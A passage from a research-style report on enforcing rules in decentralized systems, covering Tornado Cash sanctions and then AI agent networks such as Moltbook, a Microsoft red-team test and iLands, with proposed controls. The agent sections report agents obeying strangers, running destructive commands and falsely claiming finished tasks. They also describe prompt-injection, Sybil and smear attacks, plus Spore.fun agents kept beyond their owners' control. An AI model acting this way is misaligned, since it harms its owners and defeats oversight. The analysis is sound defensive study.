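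Cristodaro and colleagues found that use of the mixer fell by more than 90% within a month on Ethereum and two other blockchains. Bitquery found that deposits fell by about 90% within two months and that the mixer's activity then ran at about a quarter of its earlier level. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports a 72% drop in weekly transactions. This figure is lower because it is an average through the end of 2023, which includes the partial recovery.

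The amount of money in the pools recovered sooner. Bitquery counted about 214,000 ether in mid-2022, 88,000 that September and 126,000 by mid-2023. Cristodaro and colleagues describe a more lasting decline, but Brownworth and colleagues, like Bitquery, saw a rebound in 2023. They found that every pool except the one for the largest deposits ended up with more money than before the sanctions, so the remaining users could still hide their funds among other people's.

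### Why partial refusal only delays a payment

The sanctions could also be applied at the point where transactions are added to the blockchain. Every 12 seconds, Ethereum picks one participant, called the proposer, to add a block of transactions. Most proposers buy a ready-made block from a specialist builder. Relays pass the builders' offers to proposers, who can't see a block's contents before choosing it.

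*Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues, 2023) found that relays promising to follow the sanctions at first handled more than 80% of such blocks, though all of these relays let some forbidden transactions through. *SoK* (2022), a survey of transaction ordering on Ethereum, found a median wait of 14.9 seconds for sanctioned transactions and 8.9 seconds for ordinary ones, so the refusals delayed a typical sanctioned transaction by about six seconds.

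The arithmetic favours the user because one willing proposer is enough. If a fraction c of blocks exclude a payment, and each block is equally likely to be one of them, the average wait for a block that accepts it is

> 12 / (1 − c) seconds.

Even if 80% of Ethereum blocks exclude a payment, it is delayed by only a minute on average. An even chance of keeping it out for an hour, or 300 blocks, would require 99.8% of blocks to exclude it. A majority of validators could shut such payments out completely by rejecting any block that contains one, just as a majority on Tor can shut out relays, but Brownworth and colleagues saw no sign that anyone tried.

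In August 2023, a US district court upheld the sanctions and several large builders stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Two builders then produced over half of the blocks that still contained them. The two largest proposers, which together added about 40% of all blocks, kept accepting such blocks and got nearly all of them from one company, Titan Builder, according to Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025). A few companies were therefore keeping Tornado Cash easy to use.

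Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, argues that these proposers acted on principle, because blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid 15% to 23% less in fees than other blocks. But proposers' software normally takes the best offer available at that moment, whatever the block contains, so a proposer who never changed the settings would have behaved the same way.

### The courts and the developers

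Six Ethereum users sued the Treasury over its sanctions on Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer. They lost in August 2023 but won on appeal in the Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024). The law let the Treasury block "property", and the appeals court held that the mixer's unchangeable smart contracts were not property because nobody could own them, control them or keep others from using them. The lower court had compared the contracts to a vending machine, but the appeals court replied that a vending machine has an owner, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025).

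The court did not decide whether the Treasury could have sanctioned Tornado Cash as an organisation, as Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* points out. The Treasury did not appeal, and on 21 March 2025 it took the contracts and the website off its sanctions list. One of the developers, Roman Semenov, remained on the list, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

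The ruling gives developers an awkward incentive to give up the power to fix problems in their contracts. Contracts that someone can still change may count as property, so keeping that power leaves a team more exposed to sanctions.

Giving up control did not protect the developers from prosecution. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev within days of the sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to five years and four months for money laundering. It rejected the defence that nobody controlled the contracts, because the developers had chosen to build them that way. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 the court allowed him to prepare the appeal at home under electronic monitoring. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, another developer, of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering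 and breaking sanctions. In September Storm asked the judge to set the conviction aside.

Cases against people who run a mixer themselves are simpler. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog (Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*).

Hu and Rong argue that punishment has no effect on a decentralized system, because the code kept running despite Pertsev's sentence. They call this an incapacitation gap. They are right about the code, but they leave out that nine in ten deposits stopped.

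### Who left and who came back

The sanctions mostly drove away people who had something to lose. Wu and Bear found that the share of depositors who had received their money from centralized exchanges, which usually check customers' identities, fell from about 14% before the sanctions to under 3% afterwards. They also cite a study that found attackers used Tornado Cash in 78% of security incidents on Ethereum between the sanctions and mid-2025. Some of the most sophisticated criminals had moved to other methods by then, so the sanctions did require some effort from them.

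Bitquery dates the recovery to April 2025, the first full month after the delisting, when deposits rose by 69% and the number of depositing wallets more than doubled. Cristodaro and colleagues, whose data run to June 2025, saw no real rebound because activity was still tiny compared with 2022. Activity kept growing, and July 2026 was the busiest month in the mixer's history, with 11,419 deposits.

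That record is less impressive than it looks, because nearly two-thirds of July's deposits were of the smallest size, 0.1 ether, and together made up 0.6% of the money. On the busiest day, a single hacker supplied $44 million of the roughly $57 million deposited, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026). About a third fewer wallets use the mixer than before the sanctions, and the number of people is probably lower than the number of wallets, since one person can use many. Builders have nearly stopped refusing transactions, and *Why Ethereum Needs Fairness Mechanisms that Do Not Depend on Participants' Altruism* (2026) found too few cases to measure.

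Many lawful users moved to Railgun, a mixer that checks deposits against lists of addresses linked to thefts, scams and sanctions. Its share of mixer transactions on Ethereum's main network grew from 13% in 2022 to about 70% in 2025. Users can later prove to an exchange that their money passed the check, without revealing their other transactions. This is a gain for the sanctions' supporters, but users have to trust whoever compiles the lists not to flag honest people.

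### Freezing digital dollars

Some tokens on Ethereum have an issuer who can block transfers. A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem for ordinary money, usually a dollar. The issuers of the two largest, Tether (USDT) and Circle (USDC), can add any address to a blacklist in the token's contract, which then rejects every transfer from that address. Circle blacklisted Tornado Cash's addresses soon after the sanctions. Bitquery found that the mixer's dollar pools later went two years without a deposit, while users kept depositing ether.

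In *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) counted freezes of USDT and USDC on Ethereum from November 2017 to August 2025. The issuers froze about $1.41 billion in USDT and $108 million in USDC. When the freeze took effect, 7.3% of the USDT addresses and 18.7% of the USDC addresses were already empty. A freeze is a strong form of prevention, but it only covers money that is still at the address and held in that token. The owner can hold ether instead, which no issuer can freeze.

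Outsiders can rarely tell why an issuer froze an address. Of the 2,113 addresses that Wu and colleagues analysed, only 41 were on the US sanctions list, and another 139 appeared in court records. A further 461 had sent the kind of empty payments that phishing scammers use. The remaining 70% or so had no public explanation. The analysis excluded addresses that issuers later unfroze, so it can't show how often issuers made mistakes.

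### Age checks on Mastodon and Bluesky

New age-verification laws have tested whether governments can enforce rules on federated social networks. The laws are written as if a company runs each service.

When Britain's rules on harmful content for children took effect on 25 July 2025, Bluesky asked British users to prove their age with a face scan, an identity document or a payment card. Anyone who declined lost access to adult content and direct messages. Mississippi's law required age checks for every user and parents' consent for minors, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. In August 2025 Bluesky blocked the whole state, saying that a small team could not build such a system. The block applied only to Bluesky's own app, so people in Mississippi could still reach the same posts through other developers' apps built on the same protocol.

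Mastodon's founder, Eugen Rochko, responded that nobody could decide for the whole Fediverse to block Mississippi. The nonprofit behind Mastodon said that it had no way to comply with the law because it doesn't track its users, and that each server's operator had to decide what local law required. Mastodon's software has let administrators set a minimum age for new accounts since July 2025, but it only checks the date of birth a person types in and doesn't store it. Rochko was right about the network, but a court could still give the nonprofit orders about mastodon.social, a server it runs.

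So far, regulators have mostly focused on larger services. When Australia barred children under 16 from holding social media accounts on 10 December 2025, its regulator named ten services that had to comply, and neither Bluesky nor Mastodon was among them. A law that covers the ten largest services reaches most teenagers, and pursuing the thousands of volunteers who run small servers would cost far more per child. But regulators leave small servers alone partly because they are small, and could start pursuing them if teenagers moved there in large numbers.

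### Rules that one violation defeats

Outside pressure makes forbidden acts rarer and more expensive, which is most of what a government wants from many rules. If illegal copying falls by 90%, copyright owners have recovered most of what they can hope for. The harm from spam and small frauds is also roughly proportional to the number of cases.

Other rules fail completely the first time someone breaks them. In 2007 a film-industry group tried to remove a leaked key from the web. The key, which could be used to copy high-definition discs, was only 32 characters long, and people reposted it on many thousands of pages. Even if the group had removed nearly all of those pages, the key would not have become secret again.

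Suppose 10,000 people use a service, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it to cause a disaster in a given year. On average, they would cause ten disasters a year. If pressure drives away 90% of the users, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is still about 63% (1 − 0.999^1,000). Pressure would have to drive away 99% of the users to bring that chance below 10%.

Even this is too optimistic, because users don't leave at random. Customers of regulated exchanges left Tornado Cash much faster than thieves did. If most of the risk comes from a few determined people, a government can drive away nearly everyone else and barely reduce the chance of a disaster.

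## How agents behave on the networks that exist

The participants in the older networks were people, or programs that followed fixed rules. Language-model agents are less predictable, and until 2026 researchers had almost nowhere to observe large numbers of them dealing with strangers' agents. The best evidence now comes from one social network, one company's internal test platform and one laboratory, each with an operator who could have shut it down.

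### How an agent joins Moltbook

OpenClaw is an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February 2026. The program runs continuously on its owner's computer and can connect to the owner's messages, email and files. Owners extend it with skills, which are bundles of written instructions that sometimes include small programs. By default, a timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes to work through a list of routine tasks.

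Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site for AI agents that looks much like Reddit. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, describes how an agent joins:

1. The owner sends the agent a link to a file on Moltbook's website.
2. The agent reads the file, installs the Moltbook skill and registers an account.
3. The owner posts a message on X to confirm owning the agent.
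4. The agent adds an item to its own task list. At regular intervals, it must fetch a file of instructions from Moltbook's website and follow them.

The interval was four hours at first. Moltbook shortened it to 30 minutes on 5 February, according to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026). Whoever controls that file can give new instructions to every agent that follows it, on computers that may also hold the owners' email and passwords. Willison pointed out that owners were trusting the site's operators never to turn against them and never to be hacked. ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry of skills, has a similar warning on its listing for *AyliFox Agent*, a skill that regularly fetches new instructions from Moltbook.

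Moltbook is much more centralized than it looks. The agents run on many separate computers, but they all meet on one company's servers and take instructions from that company's file. In Reid and colleagues' terms, this is federated governance rather than an open environment.

Meta bought Moltbook for an undisclosed sum in March 2026 and hired its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Within days, Moltbook changed its terms to make users responsible for what their agents do there.

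### Who is behind the accounts

Fortune (2026) reported that Moltbook had more than 1.6 million registered agents by early February. The security company Wiz inspected the site's database and found only about 17,000 human owners behind the agents. Gal Nagli, a Wiz researcher, had told a single agent to register a million accounts.

Nagli also got full write access to the site and could have edited any post. This is alarming because the network's members read posts and may act on them. The database contained owners' email addresses and agents' private messages. Nagli helped Moltbook fix these holes. But there was also no way to tell whether an agent or a person had written a post.

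As Douceur's work would predict, counting X accounts can't show how many people own the agents, because one person can open many accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who are more optimistic about ownership, found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents' profiles, nearly all with exactly one agent each. They concluded that there were "no bot farms", which doesn't follow. About 71% of these accounts had no description and still used the default picture, and the median account had no followers. The accounts may belong to real people who rarely use X, or to a much smaller number of people who made accounts in bulk.

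### What changed when the instructions changed

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected about 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days, from 27 January to 9 March 2026. These contained little real conversation. Half of first comments arrived within a minute, but 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads, and in 85.6% of threads no comment got a reply. The main forum held 63% of posts, and nearly two-thirds of those were automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens.

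The researchers used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to find six changes, then compared the agents' behaviour in the seven days before and after each one. They had only four days of data after the last change.

| Date | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Posts that got any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
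| 8 February | On their first day, new agents may write 3 posts and 20 comments and join one new community | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | No promotion of cryptocurrency in the main forum | Crypto posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | Agents must solve a puzzle before a post becomes public; looser rules on following others | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
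| About 1 March | New, shorter task list | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

The figures only partly support Zerhoudi and colleagues' conclusion that hard constraints, such as limits and filters, immediately changed agents' behaviour, while agents ignored advice until it became a step in the task list. If the conclusion is correct, an operator could govern strangers' agents largely by editing a file.

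The limits on new agents probably don't explain all of the drop in those agents' activity, though they look like the clearest success. New agents' posts barely changed, from an average of 3.8 to 3.6 on the first day, which is still above the supposed limit of three. Nearly all of the drop was in comments, which fell from about 29 per new agent to fewer than one. A limit of 20 could have caused that only if a few very active newcomers had written most of the earlier comments. Comments were also falling across the whole site, from a peak of 2.2 million in a day in early February to under 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February.

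The cryptocurrency "filter" was a sentence in one of the instruction files. Crypto posts in the main forum fell by 83% afterwards, but the shares that Zerhoudi and colleagues report imply that all other posts there fell by about 79%, so the drop was mostly due to agents posting less. Crypto's share of the forum's posts dropped to 15% by the week before 25 February, then jumped to 53% in the week after.

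The new task list in March is the best test of whether agents follow an explicit step. Under it, agents were supposed to put replies to comments on their own posts first, yet the share of threads in which authors took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. They were also supposed to upvote whatever they enjoyed, and the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. The largest change followed a line advising agents not to post just because they hadn't posted for a while, after which posting fell by almost half. With only four days of data and several changes made at once, the effects of individual lines can't be separated. The file seems to affect how often agents act much more than how they treat one another.

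An instruction file also constrains only the agents that follow it. The most active account still running at the end of the study had carried out 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 12 milliseconds between actions. That is hard to reconcile with a limit of 100 comments a day, and no language model was reading threads and composing replies at that speed. An owner can delete Moltbook's item from the task list, or write a simple program that posts without fetching the file. Only limits that Moltbook's servers enforce can stop such a program. Like the default settings in BitTorrent clients, the file works because most people leave it alone.

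### Whether agents police one another

Moltbook also let any agent downvote posts and comments as a means of enforcement, but agents hardly ever did. Of the 6.7 million comments, 1,084 (0.016%) received a downvote. On Reddit, downvotes typically make up 10% to 20% of all votes.

Zerhoudi and colleagues ran an automatic classifier on about 2.5 million posts and comments, and it labelled 27.6% of them toxic, manipulative or malicious. The classifier is crude (it rated only 0.2% of political items as safe), but the votes are so lopsided that its errors hardly matter. Of roughly 30,500 accounts, the ten with the most harmful items produced a fifth of all items classified as harmful. Those ten accounts received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. An administrator could have removed a fifth of the harmful items by banning them, whereas members' votes made them look popular.

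The task list probably explains much of this. It included reading the feed and commenting, but for most of the period it didn't include voting. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers a larger set of 4 million posts and 19 million comments, also found that upvotes grew more slowly than the size of discussions, whereas among people they keep pace.

Manik and Wang (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in an earlier study, *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, which examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They classed 18.4% of the posts as "action-inducing" because they contained words such as "run", "use", "should" or "how to". These posts drew a higher proportion of replies that warned against something than other posts did, while openly hostile replies stayed rare. Manik and Wang see this as a form of social regulation that emerged without a moderator.

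The two studies disagree mostly because Manik and Wang counted words in replies, while Zerhoudi and colleagues counted votes. An agent that comments every half hour and never votes would produce both results.

Manik and Wang's method may also make the warnings look more like regulation than they are. It counted any reply containing phrases such as "risky" or "unsafe" as enforcement. A post about running a program on your computer will attract more talk of risk than a poem about consciousness, even if nobody means to correct the author. A long, harmless post can also easily count as action-inducing because the word "use" is so common.

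Manik and Wang's sample was also small and patchy. It had fewer comments than posts, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues collected about five comments for every post, so it must have missed most replies. Its comments amount to less than a thousandth of the larger set. A sample that size can still reveal a real difference between two kinds of post, but Manik and Wang show the difference in a chart and don't state its size. They also don't know whether any agent acted on an instruction or heeded a warning.

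Even if the warnings were sincere, an agent gives up nothing by writing one. A cautious reply doesn't remove the post, and the next agent may still do what the post says.

### An attack that no single agent could see

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test of deliberate attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5, and a timer activated them every few minutes. They could post in a forum, send private messages, trade goods and send money. By the time of the test, they had weeks of shared history.

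The platform had some basic protections. Agents had to wait 30 minutes between posts, and those with poor scores from other agents lost access to some tools. The researchers still succeeded with four kinds of attack.

The researchers sent one agent in a group of six a message, disguised as a game, that asked it to hand over private data and pass the request on. All six agents complied. The message then came back to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take. It used over 100 language model calls, for which the agents' owners would have paid.

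In one smear campaign, an attacker persuaded an agent to post a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented evidence. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes. Nothing in the public record pointed to the attacker, who never posted.

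In a Sybil attack, the attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names, and each told the victim that the other two could confirm its story. Many victims checked with the false witnesses and then disclosed private information. One victim added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions. The attack works best on careful agents that ask for a second opinion.

An attacker asked one agent to befriend another and report back. The first agent wrote its own friendly questions, and over five messages the second revealed its owner's medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact without learning who wanted the information.

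Some agents resisted the attacks. In the test with fake witnesses, one replied that "a chorus is not a credential". A few began posting warnings unprompted, and one wrote a statement about privacy that became a top post. Other agents later echoed the statement's wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

Microsoft Research treats this as an early sign of collective defence, and it is the most encouraging result in the test. But the researchers didn't compare the network with one that lacked the statement, so the later refusals may have had other causes. A popular post also spread the smear. The agents seem to have picked up whatever the forum repeated, which helped when the popular message was true.

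Testing agents one at a time could catch some of what went wrong, although Microsoft Research says none of these failures would appear in such tests. An agent that gives its owner's financial data to a stranger has already failed, and a tester could discover this by sending it one message. Separate tests would miss the later stages, in which a message returns to an agent that has already passed it on, 42 agents treat one another's comments as evidence, or a question's real author disappears after the first step. These later failures fall under rule (d), on joint harm. Microsoft's researchers could trace them because they ran the platform and had all its logs.

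The test reports no success rates for most of the attacks. Its oldest model dates from 2024, so current models might do better. One company also ran all the agents, using models from a single developer. On an open network the models would vary more, which could slow a self-spreading message, but no one would have the full logs.

Votes on Moltbook were too rare to punish anyone, while votes on Microsoft's platform had consequences but the attacker used them against an innocent agent. A reputation system therefore needs voters who are willing to vote and independent. The newer proposals for agent identity and reputation also depend on such voters.

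### Two weeks in a laboratory

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a smaller and more open-ended test. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, a chat server, stored files and persistent memory, and could run commands on a computer. Some researchers behaved like ordinary users, and others tried to cause trouble.

The study presents eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, carried out destructive commands and used computing resources without limit. Some fell for impostors. Unsafe habits also spread between agents, as they did on Microsoft's platform.

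In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the computer's state showed that it hadn't. One of the agents in Microsoft's test likewise claimed to have completed a check that didn't appear in the logs. Such false reports are a problem for enforcement because many controls rely on what agents report about themselves. Private BitTorrent trackers also relied on self-reports, and people falsified them to gain an advantage, but an agent can send a false report without anyone intending it.

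The eleven cases show that such failures happen under realistic conditions, but not how often, because the researchers deliberately looked for failures and picked representative ones.

### Add-ons from strangers

An agent can also pick up harmful instructions by installing a malicious skill, even before it interacts with another agent. ClawHub let almost anyone publish skills. In early February 2026, the security company Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, nearly all from a single campaign. These typically included instructions for the user to first install another program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency.

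At the time, the main requirement for publishers was a GitHub account at least a week old. Steinberger added a button for reporting skills, and ClawHub began to hide any skill that more than three users had reported. The rule can get a harmful skill hidden quickly, but anyone with four accounts can use it to hide a competitor's skill. ClawHub then started scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware.

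The scanners sometimes give different results for the same skill. In ClawHub's listing for *moltbook*, a skill that connects agents to the social network, VirusTotal rated it "suspicious", while OpenClaw's own scanner rated it benign with high confidence.

Such disagreements are likely to continue, because a skill consists largely of plain English. An instruction to copy a folder to a certain address may create a backup or steal the contents, depending on who owns the address. This ambiguity makes rule (c), which forbids help with certain tasks, difficult to apply. A skill that fetches new instructions every half hour can also pass a scan and behave differently the next day. A hash of the skill would not reveal the change, because the new instructions are stored elsewhere.

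Moltbook also has many links to ClawHub. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 971,325 links in Moltbook's posts and comments, most of them in comments that look like automated spam. Of all these links, 48% led to ClawHub, so agents that read Moltbook often saw advertisements for add-ons. The researchers didn't check how many of those add-ons were harmful.

### Forty emails to one professor

In September 2026, agents from iLands began to bother people who had never joined any agent network. iLands is a platform where people create agents that are supposed to earn their own living.

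The founder, Kaixin Tang, explained the economics in a statement that the journalist Smith (2026) reposted. An agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, and 1,000 tokens buy roughly a dollar's worth of computing. The average agent spends about 230 tokens a day. Without income, it runs out of tokens after two to six weeks and goes into what Tang calls "Deep Rest", from which it can recover.

Many agents looked for income by emailing strangers. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists offers such as fact-checking an article for $20 or describing what surveillance cameras showed. Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness, received about 40 emails in a week. Most mentioned Sebo's research and then asked for money or paid work.

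Tang apologised and said that neither the platform nor any person had directed the agents to do this. If so, it is a real case of rule (d). Forty polite emails to a professor are a nuisance, but each agent may have sent only one, which is unobjectionable on its own, and no agent could see the other thirty-nine.

iLands responded by adding an unsubscribe link that covers all its agents, and Tang said the company was looking at limits on sending and at ways to stop several agents from contacting the same person. Only a party that sees all the outgoing mail can do that. Had the forty agents run on forty people's own computers, Sebo would have needed forty unsubscribe links, or a good spam filter.

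The agents are much less independent than iLands says. Tang said the company was covering much of their computing cost. On 23 October 2026, iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* counted 77,508 active agents, all but 152 of them created on the platform itself. The company could limit or stop nearly all of them from its own servers.

### Spore.fun

Spore.fun, a small experiment that began in December 2024, goes much further in removing the operator. It came from people connected with Phala, a network that rents out sealed hardware called trusted execution environments. Each agent runs inside this hardware and keeps the key to its cryptocurrency wallet there. As long as the hardware stays secure, even the person who launched the agent cannot take its money or secretly rewrite its instructions.

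In one experiment, an agent raises money by issuing a token and promoting it on X, and uses its funds to pay for its hosting. If its token does well enough, the agent can launch a new agent with a modified version of its instructions. If it runs out of money, it stops. The experiment was meant to test whether agents would evolve under this pressure.

Owners are an important point of control on every other network in this section. Someone whose OpenClaw agent misbehaves on Moltbook can close the program. Sealed hardware prevents owners from doing this, although they are the people most likely to notice a problem and the easiest to hold responsible for it.

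But Spore.fun's agents still depend on many people and companies. X can suspend their accounts. They issue their tokens through Pump.fun, a company-run website, and the tokens have value only while people want to buy them. Each machine has an owner who can unplug it and may even be able to break the seal, as Chuang and colleagues did.

These are the same kinds of intermediary that governments used against Tornado Cash, and they have the same limitation. They can cut off an agent's audience or income, but they can't correct its behaviour, and an agent with money left can look for another host. An agent is easier to stop than Tornado Cash's contracts in one respect, because it has to keep paying for a computer, whereas the contracts stay on the blockchain at no cost to their developers.

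## How proposed controls for open agent networks would work

Moltbook, iLands and Microsoft's test platform each had an operator who could step in when agents misbehaved. When a furniture workshop's agent buys brass hinges from an unknown seller on an open network, there is no such operator. Engineers have proposed controls for almost every step of such a purchase. Some are in use, some exist as written standards, and some are only ideas.

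The table follows the purchase from start to finish. Its letters stand for the four test rules: (a) unaltered data, (b) spending limits, (c) forbidden tasks and (d) joint harm.

| Control | Who checks | What a violator loses | Rule | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed and vetted tools | The agent's software and the registry | Its listing | (a) | A2A's standard includes signed agent cards; tool signing is a proposal |
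| Agent IDs and signed permission | The other party | The deal | (b), part of (c) | Payment companies use versions; no general issuer exists |
| Limits on one's own agent | Its owner | The chance to exploit that owner | (b) | Available now |
| Rules for the conversation | Both agents' software | The conversation, later perhaps its ID | Part of (d) | Proposed |
| Payment protocols and escrow | Payment companies, escrow services | The payment | (a), (b) | Payment protocols in use; escrow only as an add-on |
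| Ratings | Later customers | Future business | None directly | ERC-8004 in use; NANDA in development |
| Network-wide monitoring and halts | Nobody yet | Access, for a while | (d) | Proposed |

### Finding a seller and a tool

The workshop's agent starts in a public registry, where it finds the seller and a freight company's price calculator. Reid and colleagues suggest that publishers sign each release of a tool, so that an agent can check who published the tool and reject altered copies.

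A signature doesn't help if the publisher signs something harmful. Reid and colleagues describe an attacker who contributes a routine-looking update to a popular tool. The tool still returns correct data, but it now adds an instruction to forward a copy of the agent's conversation to a specified address. Some agents obey, while others copy the instruction into summaries for agents at partner firms, and within hours it has spread to dozens of organisations. If the tool runs on the publisher's own server, the agent receives only the program's answers and never the program itself.

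Registries therefore also need people who examine tools and withdraw bad ones, and withdrawals have to reach agents already connected to those tools. The official MCP registry leaves security scanning to others, and the amount of scanning needed is growing. Reid and colleagues cite a British government study in which the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. A publisher who loses a listing can also try again under a new name.

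### Proving who sent the agent

The seller's agent then receives an order for 1,200 euros' worth of hinges and needs to know whether anyone is responsible for the order. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, lists three things that anyone dealing with an unfamiliar agent should be able to verify: that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action.

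Digital signatures can handle most of the work of proving and checking what an agent is allowed to do. For example, a workshop signs a statement that the agent holding a certain key may spend up to 5,000 euros on hardware before Friday. The agent attaches the statement to its order and signs the order with its own key. The seller's software checks both signatures and refuses any order that exceeds the permission. A thief who copies the statement can't use it without the agent's key.

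In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) also propose giving each running copy of an AI system its own ID. If one copy misbehaves, other parties can refuse to deal with it without refusing every agent built on the same model. They think IDs are most worthwhile where agents make payments or contact real people.

Signed permission also makes part of rule (c) enforceable, as in the earlier example of website scans that need the owner's signature. It doesn't help with tasks where there is no owner to ask, such as writing a phishing email.

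A hijacked agent still holds a valid key, so its orders pass every check. Permission can also go out of date. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers. While the agent negotiates over several days, someone notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's system. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it closes a deal above the new limit.

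*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes rechecking an agent's permission just before each commitment and reserving the money at the same moment. Suppose two agents share a budget with 3,000 euros left, and each wants to spend 2,000. If they check separately, both may see enough money and together overspend. Under the proposal, the first check reserves 2,000 euros and issues a permission that works once, so the second check fails.

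### Who could issue the IDs

Anyone can create a decentralized identifier, which is a name tied to a cryptographic key that its holder controls. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the simplest kind needs no registration. Such an identifier can show that today's seller is the same as yesterday's, but it doesn't solve Douceur's problem, because one seller can create a thousand of them.

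Cloud companies can issue IDs to the agents they host, but Reid and colleagues point out that these companies have no incentive to issue IDs to agents that people run on their own computers. The nearest model is Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues the certificates behind encrypted web connections. Nobody has built or funded an equivalent for agents. An equivalent would also solve only part of the problem, because Let's Encrypt confirms control of a web domain, and one person can control many domains.

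Some projects try to limit each human to one ID. Tomašev and colleagues cite BrightID, which relies on people vouching for people they know, and Worldcoin, which scans irises. Either could make false identities scarcer, though people can still sell or lend their IDs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) leaves open when an ID should reveal the user and how to stop attackers from using IDs to pick out particular agents and their users.

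Withdrawing an ID is also difficult. No central provider is in touch with everyone who might check it, so there is no reliable way to announce that it is no longer valid. Existing systems make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital agency, is setting up a group to keep agents identifiable and under human control (Constantin, 2026, *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*). The group could agree on a format, but governments or large companies would have to make people use it.

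Payment companies have made the most progress because merchants and cardholders already have contracts with them. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks see that an agent made a purchase. Visa has a protocol that merchants can use to authenticate agents. These schemes belong to the federated tier rather than to open networks.

### Limits that need nobody's consent

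A seller with a genuine ID can still be a crook. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. The workshop can put this advice into practice by restricting its own agent:

- It gives the agent only the tools the purchase requires. An agent that can't open the customer database can't leak it.
- The harness caps total spending, the rate of actions and how often the agent may call each tool.
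- The harness treats whatever sellers and tools send as data, and removes or isolates text that looks like an instruction.
- The agent keeps a separate memory for each seller, so none can learn what another offered.
- The agent works with placeholders instead of confidential details. Separate software inserts the real delivery address only in messages to an approved recipient.
- A person approves any purchase above a set amount.

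Each of these measures acts on something the workshop controls: what its agent reads, what it can do or what it sends out. Even if every other identity in the registry is false, the spending cap still holds, because it doesn't depend on a vote. A BitTorrent client can likewise reject a bad piece without anyone's agreement.

The seller can protect itself in the same way. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, warns that some agents will work inside a customer's ordinary browser session, where a website may be unable to tell them from the customer. Loosemore therefore recommends safeguards on any important action, whoever requests it: a spending cap, a new request for the person's confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These safeguards still work when an agent has no ID.

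The main drawback of these controls is that tightly restricted agents can do much less than a general assistant, though Reid and colleagues consider them suitable for jobs like giving standard answers to customers or processing claims. The right caps are also hard to choose. A filter for hidden instructions will miss some, because a message like "Please send the payment to our new account" may be normal business or fraud.

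These limits mostly protect the owner who sets them. An owner who wants to commit fraud can leave them out, so the limits do little to enforce rule (c). They also don't enforce rule (d), because agents that are each well restricted can still do harm together.

### Rules for the conversation

To negotiate, the two agents need a shared understanding of how a negotiation proceeds. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents with different principals manage without that understanding. OpenClaw agents arranged meetings between a professor and up to seven students or teaching assistants, with ten runs for each setup. In one version, every agent used GPT-5.4, while in the other, one agent, usually the professor's, used Claude Opus 4.8.

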